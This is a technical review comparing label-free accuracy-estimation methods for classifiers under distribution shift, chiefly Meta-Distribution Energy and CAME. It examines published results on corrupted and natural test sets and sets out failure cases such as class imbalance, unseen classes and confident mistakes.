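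They tested other values using a VGG-11 network on CIFAR-10. The R² describes the fit between MDE and accuracy on the corrupted sample sets, and the error appears to be an average over the natural test sets.

| Temperature | R² | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.978 | 1.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.977 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 0.974 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 0.963 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 0.929 | 3.32 |
| 10 | 0.918 | 9.50 |
| 100 | 0.923 | 10.26 |

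Error and R² were both slightly better at a temperature of $T = 0.01$ than at $T = 1$, which the paper describes as best, but the differences between temperatures below 2 are too small to matter.

At a temperature of 0.01, the energy of a CIFAR-10 image is within 0.01 × log 10, or 0.023, of the negative of its largest logit, so the other nine logits contribute almost nothing. The largest logit alone did just as well in this test, although Peng and colleagues attribute some of MDE's robustness to its use of all the logits.

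At high temperatures, the energy instead approaches minus the average logit, plus a constant that cancels in MDE. The average logit doesn't indicate whether any class stands out, and the estimates were off by about 10 points. Yet R² on the sample sets was still 0.923 at a temperature of 100, so a developer who checked only the line's fit would have had little warning of these errors.

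## How accurate are energy-based estimates on synthetic and natural shifts?

Energy-based scores follow accuracy closely on corrupted images, but the published results on natural shifts conflict. Peng and colleagues report average errors of 1.6 to 5.8 percentage points for Meta-Distribution Energy (MDE) on natural test sets. Xie and colleagues found almost no relation between MDE and accuracy on one collection of natural test sets and a weak relation on two others. The two groups ran quite different tests, which probably explains part of the conflict.

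### The original tests

Peng and colleagues used seven image datasets and one text dataset. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they trained three small networks, ResNet-20, RepVGG-A0 and VGG-11. For TinyImageNet they used ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, and for the full 1,000-class ImageNet they used already trained networks from a public library. The other three image datasets come from the WILDS benchmark: Camelyon17 (tissue slides from several hospitals), RxRx1 (microscope images of cells from different laboratory batches) and FMoW (the satellite images described earlier). In the text dataset, MNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The classifiers for this task were BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained language models.

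In the table, R² measures the fit between score and accuracy on the sample sets, averaged over networks. The errors are mean absolute errors on natural test sets, in percentage points.

| Dataset | R², AvgEnergy | R², MDE | Error, AvgEnergy | Error, MDE | Hardest natural set for MDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.957 | 0.973 | 2.88 | 1.78 | STL-10 (4.78) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.963 | 0.966 | – | – | – |
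| TinyImageNet | 0.964 | 0.977 | 3.23 | 2.15 | Video frames (6.08) |
| ImageNet | 0.953 | 0.960 | 7.52 | 5.48 | Adversarial photographs (8.42) |
| MNLI | 0.595 | 0.680 | 7.23 | 5.76 | ANLI (8.42) |
| Camelyon17 | – | – | 3.21 | 2.93 | – |
| RxRx1 | – | – | 2.86 | 1.62 | – |
| FMoW | – | – | 2.90 | 2.24 | – |

For the first four datasets, the sample sets are corrupted copies of the usual test images, with 75 sets for TinyImageNet and 95 for each of the others. R² measures how well a line fits the same sets used to fit it, so it doesn't measure the error on new sets. If the accuracies had a standard deviation of 15 points, the scatter around the line would be about 2.5 points for CIFAR-10 and 8.5 for MNLI.

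MNLI's sample sets, by contrast, are 12 separate collections of sentence pairs. Peng and colleagues call them synthetic, though only some consist of deliberately altered sentences, for example with spelling errors. The test therefore included changes of source as well as wording, and the fit was much looser. Text also differs from images in other ways, so this result alone doesn't show that the change of source loosened the fit.

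### Errors on natural sets

The errors on individual test sets vary widely around the average. For CIFAR-10, the error was at most 1.01 points on three of the four natural sets: CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, which imitate the original test set, and CINIC-10, which contains shrunken ImageNet photographs. The error was 4.78 points on STL-10, which has a monkey class instead of CIFAR-10's frog class. Peng and colleagues don't explain how they handled this difference. If they kept the monkeys, a tenth of the pictures had no correct class for the classifier to choose.

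On ImageNet, the error was between 2.21 and 4.27 points for three re-collected versions of the test set. It rose to 5.31 on sketches, 7.68 on paintings and other renditions, 8.09 on video frames and 8.42 on photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong. On TinyImageNet, sketches gave the smallest error of all, 0.47 points, so a drastic change of style doesn't always make the estimate inaccurate. For MNLI, the errors ranged from 3.96 to 8.42 points, with the largest on ANLI, whose examples people wrote to fool language models.

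The tables list only the sizes of these errors, without the true accuracies or the estimates. An error of 8 points matters more when a classifier is right 10% of the time than when it is right 80%. The direction of the error also matters, since an overestimate could lead someone to keep using a bad classifier.

Two of the reported averages are hard to interpret. Peng and colleagues write that each error is averaged over all the networks, but the CIFAR-10 average of 1.78 equals the error they give elsewhere for VGG-11 alone, so it may describe one network instead of three.

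For WILDS, it is unclear which sets were used to fit the line. The paper refers to the benchmark's official synthetic and natural sets, although WILDS consists of natural shifts. For Camelyon17 and RxRx1, it lists only three evaluation sets each. If the same three sets were used both to fit the line and to measure its error, the measured error would be too small, because a line can pass exactly through any two points and so tends to fit three closely.

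### What the extra normalisation adds

AvgEnergy measures the overall level of the energies, while MDE cancels that level and measures the spread of the energies. Both scores use the same logits and sample sets, so comparing them shows what the second softmax contributes.

MDE's error was lower than AvgEnergy's in all 26 natural-shift comparisons. Averaged over the seven datasets with natural test sets, MDE's error was 3.14 points, about a quarter lower than AvgEnergy's 4.26. The reduction was largest on RxRx1 (43%) and smallest on Camelyon17 (9%).

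The improvements in R² are much smaller, but a small change near 1 can matter. On CIFAR-10, going from 0.957 to 0.973 reduces the scatter around the line by about 21%, while on CIFAR-100 the reduction is only 4%. Peng and colleagues write that MDE consistently outperforms AvgEnergy. It does on these averages, but AvgEnergy ranked the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets by accuracy slightly better, with an average rank correlation of 0.991 against MDE's 0.989.

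In these tests, the spread of the energies predicted accuracy better than their level did. The group that devised both scores ran this comparison, and nobody else appears to have repeated it.

Peng and colleagues did not include CAME among their baselines, although they cite it and the two papers share a lead author. On CIFAR-10.1, MDE's error was 0.86 percentage points and CAME's was 0.49 in its standard configuration. With VGG-11, which both papers use, CAME's error was 1.17. Accuracy measured on CIFAR-10.1's 2,000 images has a standard error of almost one percentage point, so these figures can't establish which method is better.

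### The re-test on twelve datasets

Xie and colleagues compared MDE with ten earlier methods and with MaNo, a rival score of their own. They trained three networks, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and WRN-50-2, on each of 12 datasets and measured how well a straight line related each score to accuracy. The datasets cover three kinds of shift:

- **Synthetic:** corrupted copies of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet.
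- **Subpopulation:** four datasets from the BREEDS benchmark. Each class is a broad category, such as a kind of animal, and the test images show different varieties from the training images.
- **Natural:** PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches), Office-Home (household and office objects in four styles), DomainNet (objects in six styles) and RR1-WILDS, which is the cell data that Peng and colleagues call RxRx1.

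The next table gives the average R² for MDE and for rotation prediction.

| Shift | Dataset | MDE | Rotation prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | CIFAR-10 | 0.955 | 0.840 |
| Synthetic | CIFAR-100 | 0.986 | 0.898 |
| Synthetic | TinyImageNet | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| Synthetic | ImageNet | 0.897 | not tested |
| Subpopulation | Entity-13 | 0.921 | 0.933 |
| Subpopulation | Entity-30 | 0.925 | 0.955 |
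| Subpopulation | Living-17 | 0.918 | 0.897 |
| Subpopulation | Nonliving-26 | 0.915 | 0.913 |
| Natural | PACS | 0.045 | 0.849 |
| Natural | Office-Home | 0.339 | 0.832 |
| Natural | DomainNet | 0.419 | 0.588 |
| Natural | RR1-WILDS | 0.940 | 0.530 |

(For rotation on Living-17, the paper prints an average of 0.933, but the figures for the three networks average 0.897.)

On synthetic shifts, the re-test broadly agrees with the original results. The largest disagreement is on ImageNet, where R² was 0.897 instead of 0.960. MDE still ranked the corrupted ImageNet sets almost perfectly by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.995, so the relationship between MDE and accuracy must be closer to a curve than a straight line. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues fitted lines on 90% of the sets and estimated accuracy on the rest. MDE's average error was 1.2 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 but 6.0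 on corrupted ImageNet, as expected if a straight line fits the ImageNet results poorly.

The good results on subpopulation shifts are less independent of the synthetic results than they appear, because the BREEDS test sets in this benchmark also consist of corrupted ImageNet images. The sets differ in the type and severity of corruption. All eight synthetic and subpopulation datasets therefore test whether MDE can track the effects of corruption. Only the last four datasets test natural shifts alone, and MDE did badly on three of them.

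Rotation prediction did much better than MDE on those three. Its results are the nearest available evidence on how CAME might do, since both methods estimate a classifier's accuracy from a side task whose answers are known without labels. But rotation prediction requires a network trained for the extra task, so its figures describe different classifiers from MDE's. Its side task also differs from CAME's, which is to match copies of an image rather than recognise the image's orientation.

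Xie and colleagues chose the datasets and had an interest in showing that their own method was better. But MDE has hardly any settings that a tester could choose badly, and other competing methods did well on the same data, so careless tuning is unlikely to explain the low figures.

### One line for several classifiers

The natural-shift points appear to combine several classifiers. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper with the same lead author, has identical Office-Home results for the baselines the two papers share. It describes training a separate network on each of the four styles and testing it on the other three, which gives 12 points.

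The reported rank correlations support this reading. With 12 points and no ties, a rank correlation must be a multiple of 1/143, as nearly all the values for PACS and Office-Home are. The same design would give 30 points for DomainNet's six styles.

A low R² across such points need not mean that MDE fails for each classifier. Consider two invented classifiers, each with three test sets:

| Classifier | MDE on its three test sets | Accuracy |
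|---|---|---|
| Trained on photographs | 9, 10, 11 | 50%, 60%, 70% |
| Trained on sketches | 11, 12, 13 | 37%, 47%, 57% |

For each classifier, accuracy rises by exactly 10 points per unit of MDE, so R² is 1. A single line fitted to all six points has an R² of almost 0, because the second classifier has higher MDEs but lower accuracies. The owner of a single classifier would only need that classifier's line.

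The other scores were also computed across the same mixture of classifiers, and several still reached an R² above 0.8 on PACS. This may be because they use a common scale. Probabilities and rotation accuracies always lie between 0 and 1, but energies depend on the size of the logits, which can differ between networks for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Doubling all of a classifier's logits leaves its predictions unchanged but roughly doubles the spread of its energies when the logits are large. Combining classifiers could therefore harm MDE more than most of the other scores.

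This explanation is a hypothesis, because Xie and colleagues don't give separate results for each source classifier. But the PACS figures look like noise. Two unrelated sets of 12 normally distributed numbers have an average R² of about 0.09, and MDE's three values were all lower, at 0.003, 0.059 and 0.072. The direction of the relationship also seems to have varied between networks. The rank correlations are printed without their signs, as 0.153, 0.104 and 0.244, but their printed average of 0.065 is correct only if the first has the opposite sign to the other two.

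The re-test also omits the step that matters most for deployment, which is fitting a line on corrupted images and applying it to natural ones, as Peng and colleagues do. Xie and colleagues measured MDE's fit across the natural sets. When they used a line to estimate accuracy on natural sets, they fitted it on other natural sets, and MDE's average error was 8.5 percentage points on Office-Home and 8.7 on DomainNet. Office-Home provides only 12 data points per network, so the tenth held back for testing is one or two. Resolving the conflict would require fitting a separate line for each PACS or Office-Home classifier on corrupted copies of its training style, then using that line to estimate its accuracy on the other styles, which neither group did.

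### Differences in set size

Test set size is another possible cause, because MDE rises with the logarithm of the number of images. Every corrupted copy of a test set has the same number of images as the original, so size can't affect the results on synthetic shifts. Natural test sets differ in size. PACS has 1,670 photographs and 3,929 sketches, which alone adds 0.86 to the MDE of the sketches relative to the photographs. Sketches are probably also among the hardest pictures for a classifier trained on another style. If MDE would otherwise be lower where accuracy is lower, the extra 0.86 would counteract that drop and could hide the relationship.

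On RR1-WILDS, differences in set size could have raised MDE's R². The results seem to come from three evaluation sets, because Peng and colleagues list three and the rank correlations are all 0.5 or 1, the only absolute values possible with three points. In the WILDS benchmark of Koh and colleagues, these sets contain 40,612, 34,432 and 9,854 images, and the standard classifier's accuracy falls with set size, from 35.9% to 29.9% to 19.4%. A linear fit of these accuracies to the logarithm of set size has an R² of 0.93, almost the same as MDE's 0.940, although the size of a set contains no information about how well a classifier does on it.

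Even without this coincidence, three points would be weak evidence. If a normally distributed score had no relation to accuracy, R² would still reach 0.94 about 16% of the time. The results from the three networks also aren't independent, because the networks share the same test sets. Rotation prediction's low average on this dataset is equally weak evidence, since it comes mostly from one network with an R² of 0.031, while the other two had 0.821 and 0.740.

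Xie and colleagues don't report details that would show whether set size affected the re-test, such as whether they drew equal numbers of images from each style. If Peng and colleagues corrected for set size in their calculations and Xie and colleagues did not, the two groups were effectively testing different scores.

### Calibration and newer networks

Xie and colleagues attribute the failures of logit-based methods on natural shifts largely to poor calibration. When a shift adds errors to the logits, the exponentials in a softmax magnify them, and the classifier becomes overconfident. MDE also exponentiates the logits, so it could have the same problem.

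Their own data only partly support this explanation. They found that ResNet-18 was poorly calibrated on PACS but well calibrated on Office-Home, and MDE's R² for that network was lower on PACS (0.003) than on Office-Home (0.331). But 0.331 is still poor. On Office-Home, a much simpler score, the average of the classifier's highest probability for each image, had an R² of 0.795. Poor calibration can't explain that gap, because the classifier was well calibrated on Office-Home.

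Xie and colleagues also tested two newer designs, and those results are harder to explain away. One was a Vision Transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and the other was ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network.

| Dataset | Shift | MDE's R², ViT | MDE's R², ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Synthetic | 0.871 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-100 | Synthetic | 0.974 | 0.617 |
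| Entity-13 | Subpopulation | 0.816 | 0.868 |
| Entity-30 | Subpopulation | 0.819 | 0.959 |
| PACS | Natural | 0.180 | 0.004 |
| Office-Home | Natural | 0.217 | 0.040 |

With ConvNeXt, MDE had no linear relation to accuracy even on corrupted CIFAR-10, which had been among its easiest tests. Its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.534, so some monotonic tendency remained. Neither set size nor a mixture of training styles can explain the failure, because the corrupted sets are all the same size and there is only one source of training data. The classifier's outputs did contain the information needed to estimate accuracy, since the average highest probability had an R² of 0.936 for the same network.

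One possible reason is that MDE depends on the images with the highest energies. If ConvNeXt's highest energies vary widely from one kind of corruption to the next, that variation could outweigh the changes in the average. One could check this by comparing MDE with AvgEnergy on the same network, but Xie and colleagues did not test AvgEnergy.

The original tests could not have revealed this problem, because all their image classifiers were older convolutional networks. Anyone using MDE with a newer design should at least check how well its line fits the sample sets, since an R² near zero, as here, makes the failure visible before deployment. The failures on PACS and Office-Home are more worrying, because they may occur even when the line fits well on corrupted images.

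### Evidence since 2024

No re-test of MDE appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Deng and colleagues benchmarked 12 label-free scores in 2025, including AvgEnergy but not MDE. They used four image datasets, one of which has changes of viewpoint and other three-dimensional effects.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) tests energy as a confidence score for each image. On synthetically shifted heart images from only the two rarest classes, accuracy estimates based on uncalibrated energies were off by 62.3 points on average, compared with 15.1 for estimates based on the highest probability. Adjusting the temperature separately for each class reduced the energy-based error to 6.0 points. The test was deliberately severe and used a different method from MDE, so these results don't show how accurate MDE would be on the same images.

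## Which other changes in the data make the estimates fail?

A change of picture style alone broke the relation between MDE and accuracy on PACS. Estimates can also fail when the mix of classes changes, unknown classes appear, the classifier makes confident mistakes, or a software fault damages the inputs. Remedies exist for some of these problems, but the published tests of CAME and MDE don't include them.

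### A different mix of classes

Peng and colleagues tested MDE on mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 images in which some classes were rarer than others. They varied the imbalance ratio, which is the size of the rarest class divided by the size of the most common class, from 1 down to 0.1. The estimates remained accurate down to a ratio of 0.4, but Peng and colleagues describe them as "seriously affected" at 0.2 and below. They show the errors only in a chart.

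A ratio of 0.2 is mild compared with real data. In this test, each class was smaller than the one before it by a constant factor, so at that ratio the most common of the ten classes made up about 20% of the images and the rarest 4%. In HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion photographs used in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, the most common of seven diagnoses makes up 67% of the images and the rarest 1%, a ratio of about 0.02.

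A new class mix changes accuracy because the classifier is better at some classes than others. It also changes MDE, as in the earlier example of dogs and boats. The table uses the same two energies, −6 for every cat and −10 for every car, and a classifier that is right on 70% of cats and 95% of cars.

| Cats | Cars | Accuracy | MDE minus log *N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 72.5% | 0.30 |
| 50% | 50% | 82.5% | 1.33 |
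| 10% | 90% | 92.5% | 1.45 |
| 0% | 100% | 95.0% | 0 |

Between the first two rows, accuracy rises by 10 points and MDE by 1.03. Between the next two, accuracy again rises by 10 points, but MDE rises by only 0.12. The set with only cars has the highest accuracy and the lowest MDE. No straight line fits this pattern, even though the classifier does better on the class with the lower energy.

Part of the reported failure may come from set size rather than class imbalance. The usual way to make classes unequal is to remove images from the rarer ones. If the most common class kept all 1,000 of its images, the set would shrink from 10,000 images to about 5,100 at a ratio of 0.2 and 4,100 at 0.1. The smaller size alone would lower MDE by 0.68 and 0.89 respectively, unless the calculation corrected for it.

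Peng and colleagues suggest Lipton and colleagues' label-shift estimation as a possible remedy. It estimates the new class shares from how often the classifier predicts each class. Suppose a classifier calls 80% of cats and 10% of dogs "cat" on labelled data. If those rates hold for the new images and it calls 45% of them cats, half of them must be cats, because 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%. Developers could then give their sample sets the same mix of classes and refit the line.

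This calculation assumes that the classifier confuses cats and dogs exactly as often as before. If blur means that it now recognises only 60% of cats, an even mix produces 35% cat predictions, and the calculation gives a cat share of 36% instead of 50%. The images in the MDE test were corrupted as well as unbalanced, so the calculation would have had the same problem there. Without corruption, the class shares would give the accuracy directly, and MDE would be unnecessary.

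Peng and colleagues report no test of CAME on unbalanced classes. Imbalance probably affects it too, because pictures of the same class are often the easiest to confuse when matching copies. If one class makes up 67% of the set, each of its pictures has to be distinguished from about 85 others of the same class in a batch of 128, compared with about 13 if there are ten equal classes. Contrastive accuracy could therefore fall even when the classifier is most accurate on the most common class.

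### Energy as a confidence score for rare classes

MOVAL, the tool introduced in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, estimates accuracy by averaging a confidence score over the images. The score can be, for example, the highest probability or the negated energy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Classifiers trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident when they predict common classes and underconfident when they predict rare ones. MOVAL therefore uses labelled data from before the shift to calibrate the score separately for each predicted class.

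In one test, the developers trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on 100 times as many images of the most common class as of the rarest. They then estimated its accuracy on corrupted images from only the two rarest classes. The table gives the average errors in percentage points. The threshold methods work like ATC.

| Calibration | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 8.6 |
| One temperature for all classes | 28.8 | 39.4 |
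| One temperature per class | 27.4 | 35.9 |
| One threshold for all classes | 23.1 | 20.2 |
| One threshold per class | 15.7 | 11.2 |
| Temperature and threshold per class | 14.3 | 10.5 |

Uncalibrated energy had the smallest error, and every kind of calibration increased it. The small error was probably luck, because rescaled energies can be low even when most predictions are right, and a low estimate happens to be close when accuracy is low, as it presumably was on the two rarest classes. On corrupted images from all ten classes, uncalibrated energy was off by 29.4 points. Calibrating each class separately gave smaller errors than calibrating them all together, but the errors were still 10 points or more, which is too large for most decisions.

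The heart-scan test mentioned earlier measured errors in estimates of sensitivity rather than accuracy, and it covered all the classes, not just the two rarest. The model had to mark three parts of the heart pixel by pixel, and sensitivity is the share of a part's pixels that it finds. The scans were altered in 65 ways to simulate shifts. The error was 62.3 points for uncalibrated energy and 15.1 for the highest probability. With separate calibration for each class, energy's error fell to 4.5–6.4 points, depending on the method, and the highest probability's fell to 3.1–5.1.

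Much of the 62.3-point error probably came from the rescaling. A rescaled energy of 0.2 means the value lies a fifth of the way along the observed range, not that the prediction has a 20% chance of being right. The model classified nearly all the pixels in these scans correctly, but the accuracy estimated from the uncalibrated energies was about 81 points too low. MDE doesn't treat energies as probabilities, so neither test shows how well it would work with rare classes.

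### Edits missing from the sample sets

Peng and colleagues also checked whether MDE can handle edits that its sample sets don't contain. They used four:

- Cutout blacks out a square.
- Shear slants the picture.
- Equalize evens out the distribution of brightness values.
- ColorTemperature makes the colours warmer or cooler.

The experiment used two edited versions of each of the four natural test sets for CIFAR-10. The errors in the accuracy estimates grew with the strength of the shift, most on CINIC-10 and STL-10, but stayed below 5.92 points. The largest error before editing was 4.78 points, so the edits did not raise the maximum much.

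For CAME, Peng and colleagues applied the same four kinds of edit to the object photographs from Caltech, Pascal and ImageNet. As mentioned earlier, they report that the estimates stayed accurate, though they again show the errors only in a chart. They conjecture that contrastive learning works well on many kinds of data.

The test of CAME was less demanding than it looks, because its sample sets already include changes of contrast, colour and angle. Equalize, ColorTemperature and Shear are variations on these, so only Cutout is a new kind of change.

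A new edit makes the accuracy estimate worse if it changes score and accuracy in different proportions from the edits used to fit the line. Cutout, which covers part of a picture with a black square, could do this to CAME. The square appears in both copies of the picture unless cropping removes it, so it may help the model match them, while hiding part of the object makes classification harder. The reported results don't show this effect. But a mark that differs more clearly from picture to picture, such as a time stamp, might make matching much easier without helping the classifier.

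Peng and colleagues acknowledge that MDE needs enough samples and enough types of shift to be accurate. Developers could add more kinds of edit to the sample sets, but they can include a time stamp or a new camera's colour cast only if they know to expect it.

### Classes the classifier has never seen

A digit classifier gets every letter wrong, but CAME still gives an estimate for a set that contains letters, because matching two copies of a picture doesn't require knowing what the picture shows.

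Suppose a digit classifier is given 1,000 pictures, 600 of digits and 400 of letters. It gets 540 of the digits right, or 90%, and none of the letters, so its accuracy on the whole set is 54%. If the model matches letters as easily as digits, contrastive accuracy is the same as on digits alone, and the line gives an estimate of about 90%. If letters are harder to match, the estimate falls, but there is no reason for it to fall by the 36 points needed to reach 54%. The sample sets contained no letters, so the line can't reflect their effect on accuracy. Peng and colleagues accept that the estimate is unusable when many images belong to unseen classes.

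With MDE, the accuracy estimate could even rise. Suppose every digit has an energy of −10 and every letter has an energy of −3 because letters are less familiar to the classifier. Replacing 400 of 1,000 digits with letters then raises MDE by 3.3, and higher MDE normally goes with higher accuracy.

Peng and colleagues propose first using out-of-distribution detection to filter out images unlike the training data. They don't test this, and the filter would make errors of its own. Suppose it removes 360 of the 400 letters but also 60 unusual digits, 30 of which the classifier had got wrong. That leaves 40 letters and 540 digits, with 510 of the digits correctly classified, so accuracy on the remaining set is 510 out of 580, or 88%. A perfect estimate for the remaining digits alone would be 94%. This is also higher than the classifier's 90% accuracy on the original digits, because the filter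 has removed many of the hardest ones.

Filtering changes the scores, so developers would also have to filter the sample sets in the same way and refit the line. This matters especially for MDE, which depends heavily on the images with the highest energies. In the earlier set with energies of −10, −9, −5 and −2, removing the image at −2 lowers MDE from 4.55 to 3.02.

### Confident mistakes

Energy depends on the values of the logits but not on which class each one belongs to. The table shows invented logits for three pictures of a 7.

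| Logit for 1 | Logit for 4 | Logit for 7 | Prediction | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 7 (right) | −9.00 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | −9.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 (wrong) | −3.68 |

The third prediction is a low-confidence mistake, and its energy is higher than that of the first, which is correct. The second is a high-confidence mistake with the same energy as the first. MDE depends only on the energies, so replacing the first picture with the second would not change it.

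A fitted line can account for confident mistakes if the ratio of confident to hesitant mistakes is the same as in the sample sets. Suppose that half the mistakes in the sample sets were hesitant and that the score responds only to hesitant mistakes. A new set with hesitant mistakes on 10% of its images then gets an estimated accuracy of 80%. If only one in five of its mistakes is hesitant, its true accuracy is 50%, and the estimate is 30 points too high. Without labels, the evaluator can't tell how many confident predictions are wrong, just as no label-free method can distinguish the two worlds with identical pictures of 1s and 7s.

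CAME has a similar weakness, because matching two copies of the same photograph can stay easy when classification becomes hard. On the corrupted CIFAR-100 images in the tests by Peng and colleagues, contrastive accuracy was 98.74% and classification accuracy only 48.04%. Blur, for example, can hide the leaf shapes that the classifier may need to tell oaks from maples, which are separate classes in CIFAR-100. It can still leave the outline of the tree and the colour of the sky visible, and these are enough to match the copies.

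The line can correct for this as long as the relation between the two accuracies stays the same, but when nearly all the matches are right, small disturbances in the matching can shift the estimate a lot. Contrastive accuracy on these images can rise by only 1.26 points, so for a rising line to bring their average estimate from 45.70% to 70%, each point of contrastive accuracy would have to raise the estimate by at least 19 points. At that slope, a half-point disturbance in the matching would move the estimate by nearly 10 points.

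### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial attack changes an input slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. Peng and colleagues admit that MDE sometimes performs poorly under these attacks, because an input's energy no longer reflects the information in it. They give no error figures for attacks. The adversarial ImageNet photographs in the earlier tests are a different case, because nobody altered them to fool the classifier.

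An attacker can deliberately make a classifier confident in wrong predictions. Suppose a picture of a dog has logits of 6 for dog, 5 for cat and 0 for bus. If an attacker alters the picture so that the logits become 5, 6 and 0, the classifier predicts a cat, but the energy is still −6.32. Doing this to every image would cut accuracy from 100% to 0% without changing MDE. A stronger attack that gives logits of 5, 9 and 0 would lower the energy to −9.02, although the prediction is still wrong.

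Peng and colleagues leave a remedy to future work. Adding attacked images to the sample sets might help against a known attack, but an attacker who knows how the score is computed could alter images without changing it. Peng and colleagues report no tests of CAME under attack. CAME's matching task uses a separate output head, so an attack aimed at the classification head might leave contrastive accuracy largely unchanged, but this is only a guess.

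### Faults in the data pipeline

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* examines what happens when the world and the way it is recorded change together. Its main example is a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. Recorded activity may fall because customers are listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel. It may also fall because the software fails to link customers to their listening records and enters zeros instead, in which case they are no more likely to cancel than before.

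The researchers simulated the first change by increasing the share of less active customers, and the second by setting the activity of a random half of the customers to zero. They also combined the two. They then estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the customers who cancel and raises few false alarms. They compared three approaches:

- Importance weighting gives more weight to labelled customers who resemble the new ones, and so treats any change as a change in the population.
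- Optimal transport pairs new records with labelled ones and keeps the labels, and so treats any change as a recording fault.
- The baseline assumes that the F1 score hasn't changed.

The table shows the average error in the F1 score over 30 runs.

| Change | Baseline | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less active customers | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Missing records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
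| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well for the change it assumes and did worse than the baseline for the other. Importance weighting failed on the missing records because it gave extra weight to labelled customers with zero activity. Those customers really were inactive and likely to cancel, while many of the new zeros belonged to active customers. When both changes happened together, the baseline, which assumes that nothing has changed, was the most accurate. The two changes probably partly cancelled out, since the baseline's error was smaller than for either change alone.

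*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* proposes identifying the fault from the pipeline's records, reproducing it in labelled data and also adjusting for the change in population. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the fault from the population change generally improved the estimates. The approach depends on the pipeline recording enough about its faults, because an unrecorded fault would still look like a change in the population.

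The streaming test didn't include CAME or MDE, but image systems can have similar faults. Suppose a software update swaps the red and blue channels in 30% of images. Developers who know about the swap could make the same change to 30% of the images in each sample set and refit the line. If they don't know, the estimate may be too high or too low. MDE could rise as accuracy falls, because swapping the channels in only some images can widen the spread of energies across the whole set.

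### Warning signs

MOVAL's developers say their tool has no guarantee under arbitrary shifts. They advise users to check that the labelling rules are unchanged and that the new data come from a similar population. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, they also recommend a manual review if the estimated performance falls below the required level, if different confidence scores give very different estimates, or if the estimated class mix differs substantially from that of the labelled data.

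The last two checks need only the classifier's outputs, so they could also help users of CAME and MDE. For example, a large change in the class mix would be a reason to distrust MDE's line. But neither check reliably detects confident mistakes. MOVAL's four confidence scores are the highest probability, the entropy, the energy and a score based on the squared probabilities. None depends on which class has which logit, so all four stay the same if a shift or an attack swaps the two largest logits. The predicted class mix also stays the same if the classifier mistakes as many 1s for 7s as 7s for 1s.

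## Do other label-free signals work better?

On natural shifts, several other scores have tracked accuracy much more closely than MDE has. None of them is best in every test, and most of the tests come from people promoting one of the scores.

### Confidence

The simplest alternative is average confidence, which takes the classifier's highest probability for each image and averages it over the set. This average equals the accuracy if the classifier is calibrated on the new data, but after a shift the classifier usually isn't. When Garg and colleagues tried the method on corrupted ImageNet pictures, its estimates were off by 24.62 percentage points on average. Calibrating the classifier on labelled data from before the shift reduced this error to 8.51 points.

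Another method, the difference of confidences, starts from the known accuracy on the old data and subtracts the drop in average confidence. If a classifier was right 90% of the time and its average confidence falls from 95% to 80%, the estimated accuracy on the new data is 75%. On the same ImageNet pictures, the method's error was 7.90 points after calibration.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues propose, counts images instead of averaging. It uses labelled old data to find a threshold $t$ such that

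$$\text{share of old images with } s(x) < t \;=\; \text{error rate on the old images},$$

where $s(x)$ is the highest probability or the negated entropy. The estimated accuracy is then the share of new images with a score of at least $t$. Suppose a classifier gets 8 of 10 labelled images right, with confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50. A threshold of 0.7 puts two images below it, matching the two mistakes. If 550 of 1,000 new images score above 0.7, the estimate is 55%.

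ATC's estimate is correct whenever the number of wrong predictions above the threshold equals the number of right ones below it, so the threshold doesn't have to separate right predictions from wrong ones. ATC also needs no sample sets or fitted line, and it gives developers a way to choose the threshold that Deng and Zheng had to guess.

With entropy as the score and a calibrated classifier, ATC's error was 0.80 points on natural ImageNet shifts, 2.72 on satellite images and 1.59 on Amazon reviews. Its error was much larger when the test pictures showed unfamiliar varieties within each class, at 11.39 points on Living-17 and 18.26 on Nonliving-26. In a comparison on Living-17, ATC was off by 10.22 points without a fitted line, while the difference of confidences was off by 13.26 even after Garg and colleagues fitted a line for it on familiar varieties.

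### Agreement between models

Two networks trained on the same data with different random seeds will disagree on some images. Garg and colleagues also tested a method that takes the share of images on which they agree as the estimated accuracy:

$$\text{estimated accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = f'(x_i)]$$

This works if the networks rarely make the same mistake. If both label all 400 ambiguous shapes in the earlier digit example as 7s, they agree on every one, whether the shapes are 7s or 1s. In Garg and colleagues' tests, the error in the accuracy estimate was 4.77 points on natural CIFAR-10 shifts but 24.42 on digits.

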